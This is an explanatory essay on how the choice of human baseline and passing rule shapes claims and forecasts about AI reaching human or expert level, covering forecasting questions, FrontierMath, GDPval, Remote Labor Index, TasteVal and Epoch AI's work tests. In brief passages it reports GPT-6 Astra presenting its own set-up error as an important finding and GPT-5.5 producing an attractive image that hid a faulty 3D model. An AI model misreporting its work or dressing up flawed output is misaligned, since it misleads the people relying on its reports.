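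Somebody also has to organise the exam, and the Manifold market has a fallback in case nobody does. If no system has passed the test before 2030 and no leading system has failed it in 2029, the market resolves to its creator's estimate of the probability that an existing system could pass. Traders are therefore betting partly on the creator's opinion. The price implied a 74% chance, though the market was small.

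The question was still open on Metaculus in late 2025, when about 2,800 forecasters together gave it a 96% chance. It closes to new forecasts in January 2035.

### The "weakly general AI" question

Metaculus has a better-known question that mixes several passing rules. It first appeared as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, and publicly known of?, and the site later changed the title to ask about a "weakly general" AI system. Its author called it "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than the parity exam. In the original criteria, one system must be able to do all of the following:

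- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a chatbot that judges mistake for a person;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
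- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", to stop a developer from combining four separate programs. It must, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe what is happening while it plays the game.

The author described all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person, which isn't quite right. About three quarters of SAT takers score below the 75th percentile, which was 600 in 2016. Plenty of college graduates would have scored lower than that.

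Even a real person might not reliably pass the Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the traditional format of the finals, in which each of four judges questions a bot and a human for 25 minutes and the bot must fool at least half the judges. The essay notes that a perfect bot would sometimes lose by chance. If the judges couldn't tell its conversation from a human's, each would have to guess, and the bot would fool at least two of the four 11 times out of 16. It would fail the other 31% of the time, as would a person in its place.

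People disagree about which clause is keeping the question from resolving. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thought three of the four clauses had been met by February 2026. Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. His count is a fair guide to the abilities AI had shown, but it doesn't satisfy the resolution criteria because it combines results from three systems.

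The SAT result is also in doubt because the clause excludes any system that has seen ten or more SAT exams in training, whatever its score. A model trained on a large part of the internet has very probably seen more than that. The 75th percentile is trivial for models that now solve research problems in mathematics, but the limit on training data could still disqualify them, since a developer would have to filter out the exams and be able to show that it had.

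The Turing clause is harder to meet than Mollick's summary suggests. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* cites a study in which participants took GPT-4.5 for the real person 73% of the time. At that rate it would fool at least two of four judges in about 94% of contests, but the conversations in the study lasted only five minutes. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that this clause is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weak point can spend the remaining time on it. The chatbot also has to hide what it can do. Steve Worswick, whose bot Mitsuku won the lesser bronze prize in 2018, says a bot would give itself away by knowing, for example, the exact population of Norway.

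The essay was written before GPT-5, when Metaculus forecasters gave the question a 25% chance of resolving by July 2024. Its author found that hard to imagine, and the question had not resolved by then. Language models have become much better since, so its criticism of their conversation is out of date, but its point about adversarial judges still applies. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that people still disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test.

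The Loebner Prize contest can't settle the matter because it no longer exists. It was last held in 2019, in a different format without judges. Metaculus' question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "ambiguous". The weakly general AI question avoids this problem by requiring only a test "of the type" that would win the prize, but someone still has to decide which tests qualify.

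The Atari clause requires more than finishing the game's first level. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a player can complete that level by visiting 15 of its 24 rooms and collecting three of its four keys. A system that plays for points or progress can therefore skip the other nine rooms unless its developer directs it to explore them.

Specialised programs can find every room, but slowly. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares two exploration methods over 50 runs each. They reached the last room in 60% and 62% of runs, and the successful runs took a median of 43 million and 42 million frames. At the game's 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames, so a typical successful run took nearly twice as long as the clause allows. Both methods typically reached the fifth room within only a million frames, or less than five hours. Neither program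 could sit the SAT, so both would also fail the requirement for a single unified system.

Of the abilities the question requires, those in the Atari and Turing clauses are the most likely to delay its resolution, though a general model may already have both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which also requires a system to work out unfamiliar games. The Atari clause's target of 24 rooms in 100 hours therefore seems within reach, although the games are different and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove it.

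The remaining difficulty is largely proving that a system meets the criteria. The question can resolve on a direct demonstration or on a "confident credible statement" from the developer that an existing system meets them. The question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author settle disputes by majority vote, so an author who thinks the system qualifies needs only one expert to agree. But developers have little reason to remove SAT exams from their training data or revive a defunct Turing contest to settle a forecasting question.

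In mid-2026 the question was still open. The median Metaculus forecast was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The forecast covers both when AI will have the abilities on this particular list and when someone will satisfy the list, which could take longer.

### Votes and combined scores

A passing rule can require a machine to beat the experts' combined judgment rather than some of them individually. A majority vote of three experts is right when at least two of them are right. If each expert is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote is right 89.6% of the time. A machine with 85% accuracy would then beat each expert but lose to their vote. The X-ray model in *CheXpert* similarly beat each expert but lost to their vote on three conditions.

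Voting helps much less if the experts tend to make the same mistakes, and not at all if their mistakes are identical. It lowers accuracy on yes-or-no questions that most experts get wrong. If three experts answer independently and each is right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time. When a question has many possible answers, the most popular answer can be right even if most experts are wrong, because their votes may be split among different wrong answers.

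A combined human score is more generous to people than a vote, since a question counts as correct if any one person gets it right. Three independent experts, each with 80% accuracy, would have a combined score of 99.2%. A real committee might not achieve that, because its members would have to recognise which of their answers was right without the answer key used to calculate the combined score.

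This makes it a sensible bar for claiming that a machine can solve problems nobody in a group can solve, but a poor one for claiming that the machine is as good as a member, because a machine could be much better than every member and still fail.

### Eight teams and one machine

Whether o4-mini-medium beat the humans in Epoch AI's 2025 FrontierMath competition depends on how the human score is defined. The model solved 22% of the 23 problems, more than the eight teams' average of 19% but less than the 35% they solved combined. Individual teams generally solved between 13% and 26%.

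There were so few problems that each was worth more than four percentage points. The average team solved about 4.4 problems, the model solved five, and the teams between them solved eight. The model beat the average team by about half a problem, and would have been below average if it had missed one more. Epoch AI treats the model and the average team as roughly equal. A team at the top of the usual range solved six, so the model would have lost by one problem under a best-team rule, and it lost by three under the combined rule. At least one team solved each problem the model solved.

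Combining the teams gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. If each team independently has a one-in-five chance of solving a problem in the time available, the chance that at least one of the eight solves it is 83%. Humans would usually get credit for that problem in the combined score, even though any one team would usually fail.

The actual results were less lopsided. The eight teams solved an average of 4.4 problems each, which makes about 35 correct answers, but these covered only eight different problems. Each of those eight was solved by more than four teams on average, and no team solved the other 15. If all 23 problems had been equally hard and the teams' results independent, the combined score would have been about 81%. The extra attempts did raise the human score from 19% to 35%, but they helped little with problems that were too hard for all the teams.

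Some of that increase also makes up for gaps in the teams' expertise, which put the humans at an unfair disadvantage. Sixteen of the problems were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics or number theory, and no team had an expert in all four. A team without a topologist may have missed a topology problem that a fully staffed team would have solved. A fully staffed team's score would therefore fall between the average and the combined score. Epoch AI put the fair figure at about 20% to 30%, a range that includes the model's score.

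The time limit also held people back. A team of four or five had at most 22.5 person-hours for 23 problems, or less than one person-hour per problem. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours.

People's score on the whole benchmark is even harder to estimate. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath at the time. When Epoch AI adjusted for this, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini-medium about 37%, although it scored only 19% on the full benchmark. The easier problems in the competition may have been unusually easy for their level, which would make the adjusted human scores too high as well. Epoch AI still thought the most informative human baseline was somewhere between 30% and 50%.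 The 35% that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used for its "committee of domain experts" comes from the competition problems alone.

Giving the model eight attempts too would have made the comparison fairer. Researchers call the share of problems solved at least once in eight runs *pass@8*, and the score from a single run *pass@1*. Extra attempts help models. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a test of 48 exceptionally difficult problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs, and eight different problems (17%) across both.

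Different models' results can be combined in the same way. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that AI had now solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, which gives a combined machine score of 100%. Comparing that score with an average human team's 19% would repeat the original unfairness, this time in AI's favor.

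Single models have since far exceeded all of these human scores. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4 in June 2026, and OpenAI reports 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra. These figures aren't exactly comparable with the competition's, because Epoch AI released an update in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. But even the highest estimate for humans was 52%, so the choice between an average and a combined score, which decided the result in 2025, no longer affects it.

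## Measuring the people and matching the conditions

A passing rule depends on the human results that somebody has collected. If the people tested were rushed or poorly chosen, a machine can beat the "experts" without being as good as a real expert. A machine that knows every correct answer can also fail if the answer key has too many errors.

In *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on earlier work on AI testing and on measurement theory, the study of how to measure things, such as ability, that can't be observed directly, to build a framework for assessing human baselines. They used it to review 113 baselines from tests of AI models. They concluded that existing baselines are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure differences between human and model performance, including the "super-human"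 performance that people often claim for models. They published the framework as a checklist for researchers to fill in when they report a baseline.

Poor documentation should be the easier fault to fix. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state how many people took the test, how they were qualified and recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. Readers need these details to tell a strong baseline from a weak one. It also asks developers with no human baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and to offer another reference point. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in no report.

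### Finding experts and getting their best work

The tester has to define the reference group before recruiting anyone, and define it narrowly enough that membership predicts skill at the task. "Doctors" is too broad for a test of reading heart scans, because most doctors never read them. The FrontierMath teams had a milder version of this problem, because they had gaps in expertise.

Screening can be too strict as well as too lax. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, required applicants to have at least four years' experience and a record of recognition, promotion and management. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Those accepted averaged 14 years' experience. This is a good way to find excellent professionals, but many competent employees have never managed anybody.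 A model that equals this group is probably better than the typical person in the job.

Recruits also need a reason to try. Suppose careful experts score 80% on a test with four options per question, but a quarter of the recruits rush through it and guess. The guessers average 25%, which pulls the group's mean down to 66%. A machine that scores 70% would beat the "expert" average despite scoring ten points below the experts who tried. The median would fall much less, which is a reason to prefer it when effort is in doubt. A flat fee makes the problem worse because it rewards people for finishing quickly. Hourly pay or a bonus for correct answers would be better.

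The tester also needs enough people. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the average of four experts has a 95% margin of error of about 19 points. With 24 experts the margin is about five points, and with 100 it is a little over two. These margins assume that the experts are a random sample of their profession. Volunteers usually aren't a random sample, and recruiting more of them doesn't correct for that.

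### Equal time, tools and attempts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) worked hard to give people and machines the same conditions. Their benchmark measures part of what AI researchers call research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Each of its eight tasks is a research problem like those AI companies work on, such as choosing training data for a language model.

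Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks, including some who had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review before starting. At that stage, the experts had only a rough idea of the problem they would face. The preparation makes the comparison fairer, because a language model was trained on much of the relevant research, while an expert may not have looked at it for a year.

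In the test, people and models only design experiments and interpret the results, and the human experts can't use AI for either task. A separate AI agent, the Coder, writes and runs the code, so a good researcher isn't penalized for programming slowly. The Coder isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. Everyone gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and a 120-hour time limit.

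At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the bar. With 24 experts and eight tasks, each task got about three attempts, which puts the bar at about the 75th percentile of the group on average. A model's score is instead the average of all its runs, usually six per task. A model that matches the bar is therefore better than a typical expert from the group, and no single expert had to reach the bar on all eight tasks.

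Jaffe and Sherburn score a model by how much computing it needs compared with the best expert. If the best expert takes 20 hours of chip time to reach a result and the model takes 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The whole interval is above 1, so the model beat the best-expert standard. The interval is wide mainly because results varied enormously from task to task. Each task also had so few experts that we can't tell much from the interval about how different experts would have done.

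Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data and checked whether this mattered by rescoring every model and the experts on the other seven tasks. The resulting multiplier, 2.25, was almost the same. Comparisons between models aren't always this careful. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had left out nine tasks that used a fallback model.

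In a separate experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four tasks, because real research rarely comes with a clear score. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 1.12 on those tasks under normal conditions, slightly above the experts, and 0.54 without the score. But the experts had done the tasks with the score, so the conditions no longer matched, and the experts might also have done much worse without it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore treat 0.54 as a lower bound. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

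They also checked whether working through the Coder had held the models back. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well when it designed the experiments and wrote the code itself (0.80) as when it worked through the Coder (0.84).

Cost was the only thing they left very unequal. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, about 32 times as much, including salary at $119 an hour. Jaffe and Sherburn think models could do significantly better with the same budget as the people.

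A comparison can't give a model and a person the same time, money and number of attempts all at once. A model works faster than a person, so equal time lets it consider more ideas, while equal spending lets it make more attempts. An employer choosing between them should compare what each produces for the same money. To find out whether a model has an expert's skill, it makes more sense to fix the number of attempts and the experimental resources, as TasteVal mostly does.

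The ban on AI assistance also suits some questions better than others. It gives a clean measure of what people can do alone, but many professionals now work with AI. A test of whether a company still needs its researchers should compare the AI with researchers who can use it, because they may still produce better work than the AI does alone.

### Errors in the answer key

Errors in a test's answer key can make a bar unreachable by correct answers alone, even when the human baseline is good. Suppose a test has 200 questions and the key is wrong on 16 of them. Someone who answers every question correctly scores 92%. If a bet sets the bar at 95%, a machine can pass only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key, which may mean it saw the key in training.

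Errors in the answer key matter less when the machine is compared with the experts' own score on the same test, because the errors lower that score too. If the experts know the answers to 80% of the questions and the errors are spread evenly, they score about 74%, and so does a machine that is equally good. But errors lower high scores more than low ones, because a wrong key takes a point from anyone who had the right answer and usually doesn't affect anyone who didn't. A machine that is far better than the experts will therefore seem to have a smaller lead than it does.

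Serious errors are common enough to plan for, as the many corrections to FrontierMath show. In October 2026 Epoch AI also published verdicts on four other benchmarks, judging one sound and three flawed (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It couldn't reach a verdict on another four for lack of information. A benchmark can have flaws other than errors in its answer key, so these verdicts don't give an error rate.

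Before anyone sets a bar near 100%, independent experts should recheck a sample of the answer key, including every question where strong contestants agree on a different answer. If the experts estimate that 5% of the key is wrong, the bar has to be below 95%.

### Judging work that has no answer key

Most paid work has no answer key, so somebody has to judge whether a machine has done it as well as a professional. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a test by Epoch AI each do this differently.

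| | Human standard | What the test counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Work by an experienced professional | Comparisons in which judges find the AI's work as good or better | 47.6% for the best model in 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | Work by a paid freelancer | Projects on which the AI's work is at least as good | 2.5% in October 2025, 41.3% in November 2026 |
| Epoch AI's test | What Epoch AI expects from its employees | Requirements met, and tasks that meet the full standard | No task passed by any of six models in November 2026 |

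In GDPval, professionals supply a task from their own work, which takes them seven hours on average, along with the finished product. Other people in the same occupation then rank that product and the AI's by preference, with both unlabelled. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models tested in 2025, won or tied 47.6% of the time on a set of 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models equalled or beat the experts on "just over half the tasks", which doesn't match the 47.6% unless they counted differently.

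A score of 50% for wins and ties together would be below parity. If a machine and an expert are equally good and the judges call a tie one time in five, the machine wins 40% of the time and ties 20%, so it scores 60%. Counting each tie as half a win puts parity at 50%.

Unreliable judging makes a machine look closer to parity with the expert than it is. GDPval's judges agreed with each other 71% of the time. If there were no ties, and each judge independently had the same chance of recognising the better product, that chance would be about 82%. A machine that was truly better than the expert on 30% of tasks would then appear to win 37%, because the judges would mistakenly prefer it more often than they mistakenly rejected it. A machine that was better on 70% would appear to win 63%. Some of the disagreement may just reflect differences in taste, though, in which case there is no right verdict.

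The judges may also have guessed which product came from a machine. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the writing, and xAI's model Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a client would accept an AI's work on freelance projects. It uses 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, collected mostly through the marketplace Upwork. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the AI passes if a majority find that its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and that a reasonable client would accept it. The best AI agent passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

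Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of the evaluators' skill. When almost every project fails, evaluators can agree often even if they can't tell good work from bad. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would agree about 94% of the time. The high agreement does show that nearly everything was rejected, which supports the conclusion that AI agents did badly, but it reveals little about how well the evaluators would judge closer cases. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

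In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the professional who produced the human work also wrote or supplied the brief, and so may have known things about the job that the brief leaves out. It would be fairer to compare the AI with another professional who saw only the brief.

Testing a second freelancer would also help in interpreting the Remote Labor Index, where the human baseline is 100% because the original freelancer's work is the standard. The second freelancer would presumably fail some of the projects. If they passed 80%, a machine that passed 41% would be about halfway to human level, and if they passed 50%, it would be about four-fifths of the way.

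The difference between 47.6% and 2.5% in 2025 probably comes mostly from the tasks, since the passing rules are similar. Both rules compare the AI with one professional and count equal work as a success. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as kinds of work shared by many professions, such as writing and web research, whereas many of their own projects need specialised design, audio or video software. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI's deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, and some deliverables had more than one of these problems.

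The score has risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in an update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Some of the early rise may have come from the harness, the software around the model, because the update used a better one. In the original study, GPT-5 scored 1.7% in one harness and 0.8% in another, though that was a difference of only two projects.

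Human judges are expensive, so testers would like to replace them with AI. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes an attempt to do this for the Remote Labor Index. The AI judge ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score human judges gave it, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was faulty. A judge had to open and inspect the 3D model to notice. An AI judge may be good enough for choosing between two models but would be a bad way to settle a bet on whether a model had reached 15%.

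### An average score or a finished job

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each task has a list of requirements that Epoch AI would expect an employee's work to meet. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average of 65%. A model needs 100% on a task before Epoch AI would hand it over, so this average does not mean that AI can do about two thirds of the work. Hong and colleagues write that they would have rejected or revised every one of these submissions if a person had made them.

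One mistake can ruin work that is otherwise good. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who didn't check the set-up would have drawn a false conclusion, however many other requirements the report met.

The next month, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models, including two new ones. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but again no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch AI would expect of a contractor on the data centre analysis task. The outcome of a bet on "professional quality" in that task could have depended on whether the bettors meant an employee or a contractor.

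The verdict that no model passed any task is slightly too harsh. In October, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, the number of passes will stay at zero however much AI improves. The standard is also what Epoch AI expects of its staff, and an employee's first draft might miss some requirements too.

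Ranking two machines by average score can give the opposite order from ranking them by the number of tasks they finish. Suppose one machine meets 80% of the requirements on each of ten tasks, and another meets all of them on six tasks and 40% on the other four. The first has the higher average, 80% against 76%, but it finishes none of the tasks. An employer can give the second machine six of the tasks without supervision, but can't give the first any.

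The number of finished tasks can also jump after a small improvement in the average share of requirements met. If a task has 20 requirements and a machine meets each with 95% probability, independently of the rest, it finishes the task perfectly only 36% of the time. At 99%, it does so 82% of the time. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster, so perfect results are more common than these figures suggest at the same average. Even so, someone who tracks only the pass rate could see little progress for a long time and then a large, sudden gain.

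Other tests of office work now use strict rules too. According to IBTimes UK, a submission on one legal benchmark scores zero on the main measure if it contains a material factual error, such as an invented citation. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts. Its average accuracy per attempt could have been anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the other questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. Comparing the 62.5% with the scores of people who took the test once would be unfair to the model, since a person might also make a mistake at least once in five attempts.

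### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose a machine competes with professionals and the judges prefer its work in 52 out of 100 comparisons, with no ties. The standard error of a share *p* from *n* independent comparisons is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is five percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the machine's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 62%. If the machine and the professionals were equally good, the machine would still win 52 or more of the 100 comparisons 38% of the time.

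A machine with a true win rate of 55% is slightly better than the professionals, but 100 comparisons would probably fail to show it. The chance that the confidence interval would be entirely above 50% is less than one in five.

The sample size needed depends on how much risk of missing a real difference the tester accepts. A common choice is a 20% risk, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The true win rate then has to differ from 50% by about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to exclude 50% from the interval, and another 0.84 to raise the chance of excluding it to 80%. With a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 0.5/√*n*, so detecting a five-point gap requires 2.8 × 0.5/√*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* = 784.

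| True win rate | Comparisons needed for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 50% |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 200 |
| 70% | about 50 |

Halving the gap between a true win rate and 50% quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect the gap. GDPval's judges took over an hour for each comparison, so they would need more than 780 hours to detect a true win rate of 55% and nearly 5,000 hours to detect one of 52%.

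These numbers apply only if the comparisons are independent. In GDPval, each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times and three judges assessed each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons. If these were independent, the margin of error on the 47.6% would be about two points. But a model that misunderstands a task may do so on all three attempts, and all nine comparisons for a task use the same professional's work. If the nine verdicts on each task were always identical, the test would be equivalent to only 220 independent comparisons, and the margin would be nearly seven points. The true margin is somewhere between the two. A tester with money for more comparisons will usually learn more from new tasks by new professionals than from more verdicts on the same tasks.

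Bettors also have to decide whether just the measured win rate must exceed 50% or its whole confidence interval must. With 100 comparisons, a machine whose true win rate is only 48% has about a 31% chance of winning more than half. Requiring the whole interval to be above 50% nearly eliminates that risk, but then a machine slightly better than the professionals will usually fail. With 784 comparisons, the 48% machine's chance of winning more than half falls to about 12%, and a machine with a true win rate of 55% passes the stricter rule four times out of five.

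## How the height of the bar moves the forecast date

Raising a bar postpones the date on which a machine passes it. The length of the delay depends on how far apart the two human levels are and how fast machines are improving:

delay = (higher human level − lower human level) ÷ machines' gain per year

Suppose the best expert in a field is two points above the typical expert on some scale of ability. If machines gain two points a year, they will match the best expert one year after they match the typical one. If they gain half a point a year, they will take four years. Two forecasters who expect these different rates can agree on when machines will match the typical expert and still disagree by three years on when they will match the best.

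The rate also determines how far an error in the human baseline moves the date. An error of half a point moves it by three months at the fast rate and by a year at the slow one. On FrontierMath, models went from roughly an average team's level to far above every estimate for humans in little more than a year, so choosing the wrong human score would not have changed the date much.

The formula assumes steady progress, but new models come out every few months, and a single release can pass two nearby bars on the same day. If people improve too, the gap closes only at the machines' rate of improvement minus theirs.

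### Human groups on one scale

To use the formula, a forecaster needs a scale that covers both people and machines. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that were tested on several of them, and gives a model more credit for doing well on harder ones. Forecasters can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used a closely related method for its ladder of human groups. It then extended a straight line through the scores of the three best models at each date to estimate when machines would reach the top of the ladder.

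| Human group | Estimated capability | When the best models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

Top performers are 1.99 points above the experts, who are 1.99 points above average people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, is at the expert level. To reach the top performers' level by October 2027, about two and a half years later, models would have to gain 0.8 points a year. At half that rate, they would reach it in spring 2030.

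The Lab's 95% confidence interval for the last date, May 2027 to March 2028, looks too narrow. The top performers' level is based on two scores of 90%, one from an olympiad gold medallist on the mathematics test MATH and the other from a top player on GeoBench, which tests how well people can guess where photographs were taken. If the top performers' true level were 0.4 points higher, the date would move by six months, even if the forecast of AI progress were perfect.

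The scale also leaves out common-sense puzzles, and including them would put average people above the experts. The Lab tried to correct this by guessing how each group would have scored on tests it hadn't taken. That moved most of the expert groups back above average people but still left average people higher than they should be. On a scale that ranks average people above experts, machines would reach expert level before average level. That order makes some sense, since models could answer PhD-level science questions before they could solve some puzzles that most adults find easy. But it means no single number can give the delay between "average" and "expert" for every kind of task.

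The Lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), therefore estimated skills separately. Its results, from the end of August 2026, can also be used to check the October 2027 projection.

| Skill | Best models in August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Long tasks done as an agent | About level with skilled generalists | Past a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
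| Abstract puzzles | Above average people, below experts | Level with experts by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |

On science tests, machines passed the top performers more than a year earlier than projected. The Lab puts the probability that they have passed each human group on these tests at 85% to 95%. On WMDP Chemistry, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, people with PhDs in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The Lab attributes such leads to how much models can recall across a whole field, so these results are better evidence of memory than of research ability.

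The other projections are less certain. The data contained only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker, so very different estimates could fit it. The Lab ran its estimation ten times, and six of the runs gave the dates in the table. The other four fit the scores equally well, but they put models still below average people on puzzles and about to pass every human group on agent tasks. The Lab also assumed the order of the human groups by requiring experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything. It moved the olympiad medallist from the top performers to the experts, so "top performer" no longer meant the same people.

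Soon afterwards GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that the mid-2028 forecast for puzzle-solving may be too late. However, ARC-AGI-3 isn't one of the three tests that mainly define that skill.

### From beginner to champion

In older fields of AI, raising the bar from beginner to champion level added decades. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Beginners have an Elo rating of around 800 and the highest human rating on record is 2882, so programs gained about 42 points a year on average. At that rate, a bettor who set the bar at 2800 instead of 2000 would have waited an extra 19 years.

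AI Impacts notes that chess programs have probably raised the record human rating, since the best players learn from them. If programs gain 42 points a year and the best players gain two, the gap closes by only 40 points a year.

Programs for the board game Go took more than 30 years to cover the same range, reaching beginner level some time before 1987 and passing the best players in 2017 (AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020)). Image recognition programs crossed the human range much faster. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that programs needed over 14 years to match an untrained person at naming what is in a photograph, but only three more to match a trained one. The human range there was probably much narrower, because the training was practice at sorting pictures into the test's categories,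 while years of study separate a chess beginner from a world champion.

*The range of human intelligence*, another essay by AI Impacts, argues that people differ widely in ability and that machines have usually crossed the range gradually. But a wide range doesn't guarantee a long delay. By the Lab's dates, language models went from average to expert in two to three years. Machines took decades to get from beginner to champion level in chess, and someone who expects the same delay for language models would be applying chess's rate of progress to a field that moves much faster. The comparison is loose, since the Lab measured scores across many exams and chess ratings measure one skill.

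### AI against human forecasters

Predicting world events is a good test of how much it matters which humans AI is compared with, because people have compared it with several groups of forecasters. The general public is the easiest to beat. Metaculus compares AI with the combined predictions of its community and with paid Pro Forecasters. The best known group is the superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study described by the Hindustan Times found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

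In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) announced a projection that AI would pass its community by April 2026 and its pros by mid-2027. Raising the standard from the community to the pros therefore made the forecast date more than a year later.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with the public and with superforecasters. It originally used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. In the 2024 results in ForecastBench (2025), the best model scored 0.122, almost matching the public's median forecast at 0.121, while the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096. By October 2025, the public had fallen to 22nd on the leaderboard, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, but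 superforecasters still led GPT-4.5, scoring 0.081 to its 0.101.

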